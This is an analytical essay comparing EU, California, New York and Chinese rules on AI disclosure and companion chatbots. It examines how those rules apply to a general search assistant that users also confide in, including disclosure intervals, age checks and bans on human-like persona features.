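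Under Article 50(1), the provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they learn it is an AI by the first interaction, unless this is obvious. In guidelines dated July 20, the European Commission (2026) interprets "obvious" to mean that there is almost no doubt. The exception covers a coding assistant open only to professional developers, but not a public help-desk chatbot. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is the word "assistant," which could describe a person.

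The guidelines exclude AI search that retrieves information without generating or changing content. They cover chatbots, and even one prompt and one reply can count as an interaction. An AI-written summary above search results is a close case. Its operator could argue that it lacks the "genuine conversational or responsive character" that the European Commission requires, but that argument is weaker if users can ask follow-up questions.

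One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as companion apps, systems that children use, and health, legal or financial advice. That list covers a lot of what people ask search engines. The stated aim is to help people decide how much to trust what they read, although the labeling experiments suggest that a notice about identity does little by itself to help them decide.

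The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the companion chatbot law cited in the suit over Google's AI Mode, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, or "productivity and analysis related to source information." Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users, and must clearly disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must always disclose this to users they know are minors, and remind them at least every three hours.

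A second law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, replaces those duties toward minors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires periodic notices in language suited to children, and reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human. These requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. The bill does not delay the repeal of the old duties, and California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the state may have neither set of rules for six months. The general duties to notify misled users and protect suicidal users would continue.

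New York's companion law, in force since November 5, 2025, protects adults as well. The New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things together: remembering past sessions to personalize the exchange, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. Systems "primarily designed and marketed" for research or technical assistance are exempt.

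**China.** Rules from five agencies on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. They apply to services that simulate a person's traits and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They exclude customer service, work assistants and "knowledge Q&A" if these involve no such interaction. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind those who show signs of dependence, and give a further notice after every two hours of continuous use. The rules also forbid providers to cater to users excessively or manipulate their emotions.

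Reminders that appear after two or three hours will rarely reach people using a tool for reference, and they may also miss heavy users. Under New York's rule, a person who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every night would get only the opening notice.

### When the search engine is also a confidant

The companion laws work well enough when information tools and companions are separate products, such as a catalog chatbot that only finds books and an app that sells virtual girlfriends. They are harder to apply to a general assistant that one person uses for both purposes. A user might look up bus times on Monday, then write at two o'clock on Thursday morning that her husband has left. On Friday the assistant, which remembers this, might ask how she slept.

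| Rules | What decides coverage | Is this assistant covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Whether it interacts directly with people | Yes, from Monday |
| California, SB 243 | What it is capable of, unless it has only an excluded use | Probably, from Monday |
| New York, 2025 law | Its design, features and marketing | Arguably, on Friday |
| China, 2026 rules | Whether it provides ongoing emotional interaction | Unclear, but more likely as the week goes on |

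It is unclear whether California's law covers general-use chatbots, because lawmakers had companion products in mind. An analysis of the bill by the California Legislature contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with products marketed as companions. However, CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example of what the law would cover, and the law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, not how they are marketed. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that plaintiffs might apply the definition to any chatbot with human-like features.

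In New York, Friday's question could bring the assistant under the law because it is unprompted and about the user's emotions. An operator can avoid coverage by not having its assistant ask such questions, which is decent practice for a search tool anyway. But even if the assistant had all three features, a company could argue that it is exempt because it was designed and marketed as search, though the marketing doesn't change the user's situation at two in the morning.

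New York's newer law closes most of that gap for children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York Legislature's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that provides ongoing, adaptive responses. A research tool is exempt only if it is *unable* to respond on other topics. A general search assistant can't meet that condition because it responds on many topics.

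The law bans twelve kinds of feature unless the operator has first used an approved method to check that the user isn't a minor. Several of the bans concern persona and tone. Without the check, the assistant must not suggest that it experiences human emotions, present anything as its personal opinion, flatter the user, or imply a personal relationship. An operator that doesn't check ages must withhold these features from everyone, so the law could lead general assistants in New York to adopt the plain manner of a reference librarian.

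Most of that would not harm a search tool. The AI Overview's reply to a phrase somebody looked up, "The feeling is mutual," is the sort of sentence the law is meant to cover. Milder sentences are harder to judge. "Sorry about your dog" might count as a claim to human emotion, although nearly everyone reads it as politeness. A cautious company could write "That's a sad loss" instead. Its lawyers could also delete the condolence altogether, which would make the reply worse.

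A rule that covers too many products does little harm if it only requires a short notice. Requiring age checks does more harm, because people ask search engines about abortion, debt and violent partners partly to avoid identifying themselves. New York requires at least one age-check method that either needs no government ID or preserves anonymity, so a method that needs no ID can comply without being anonymous.

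A better rule for mixed products would require the basic notice in every conversation and apply the companion duties according to what happens in it, such as long sessions, remembered confidences or talk of self-harm. The European guidelines come closest, since they call for reminders when the context becomes riskier. The drawback is that the operator can notice that Thursday's conversation differs from Monday's only by using software to classify what the woman writes about her marriage, and the operator should tell her about this classification too.
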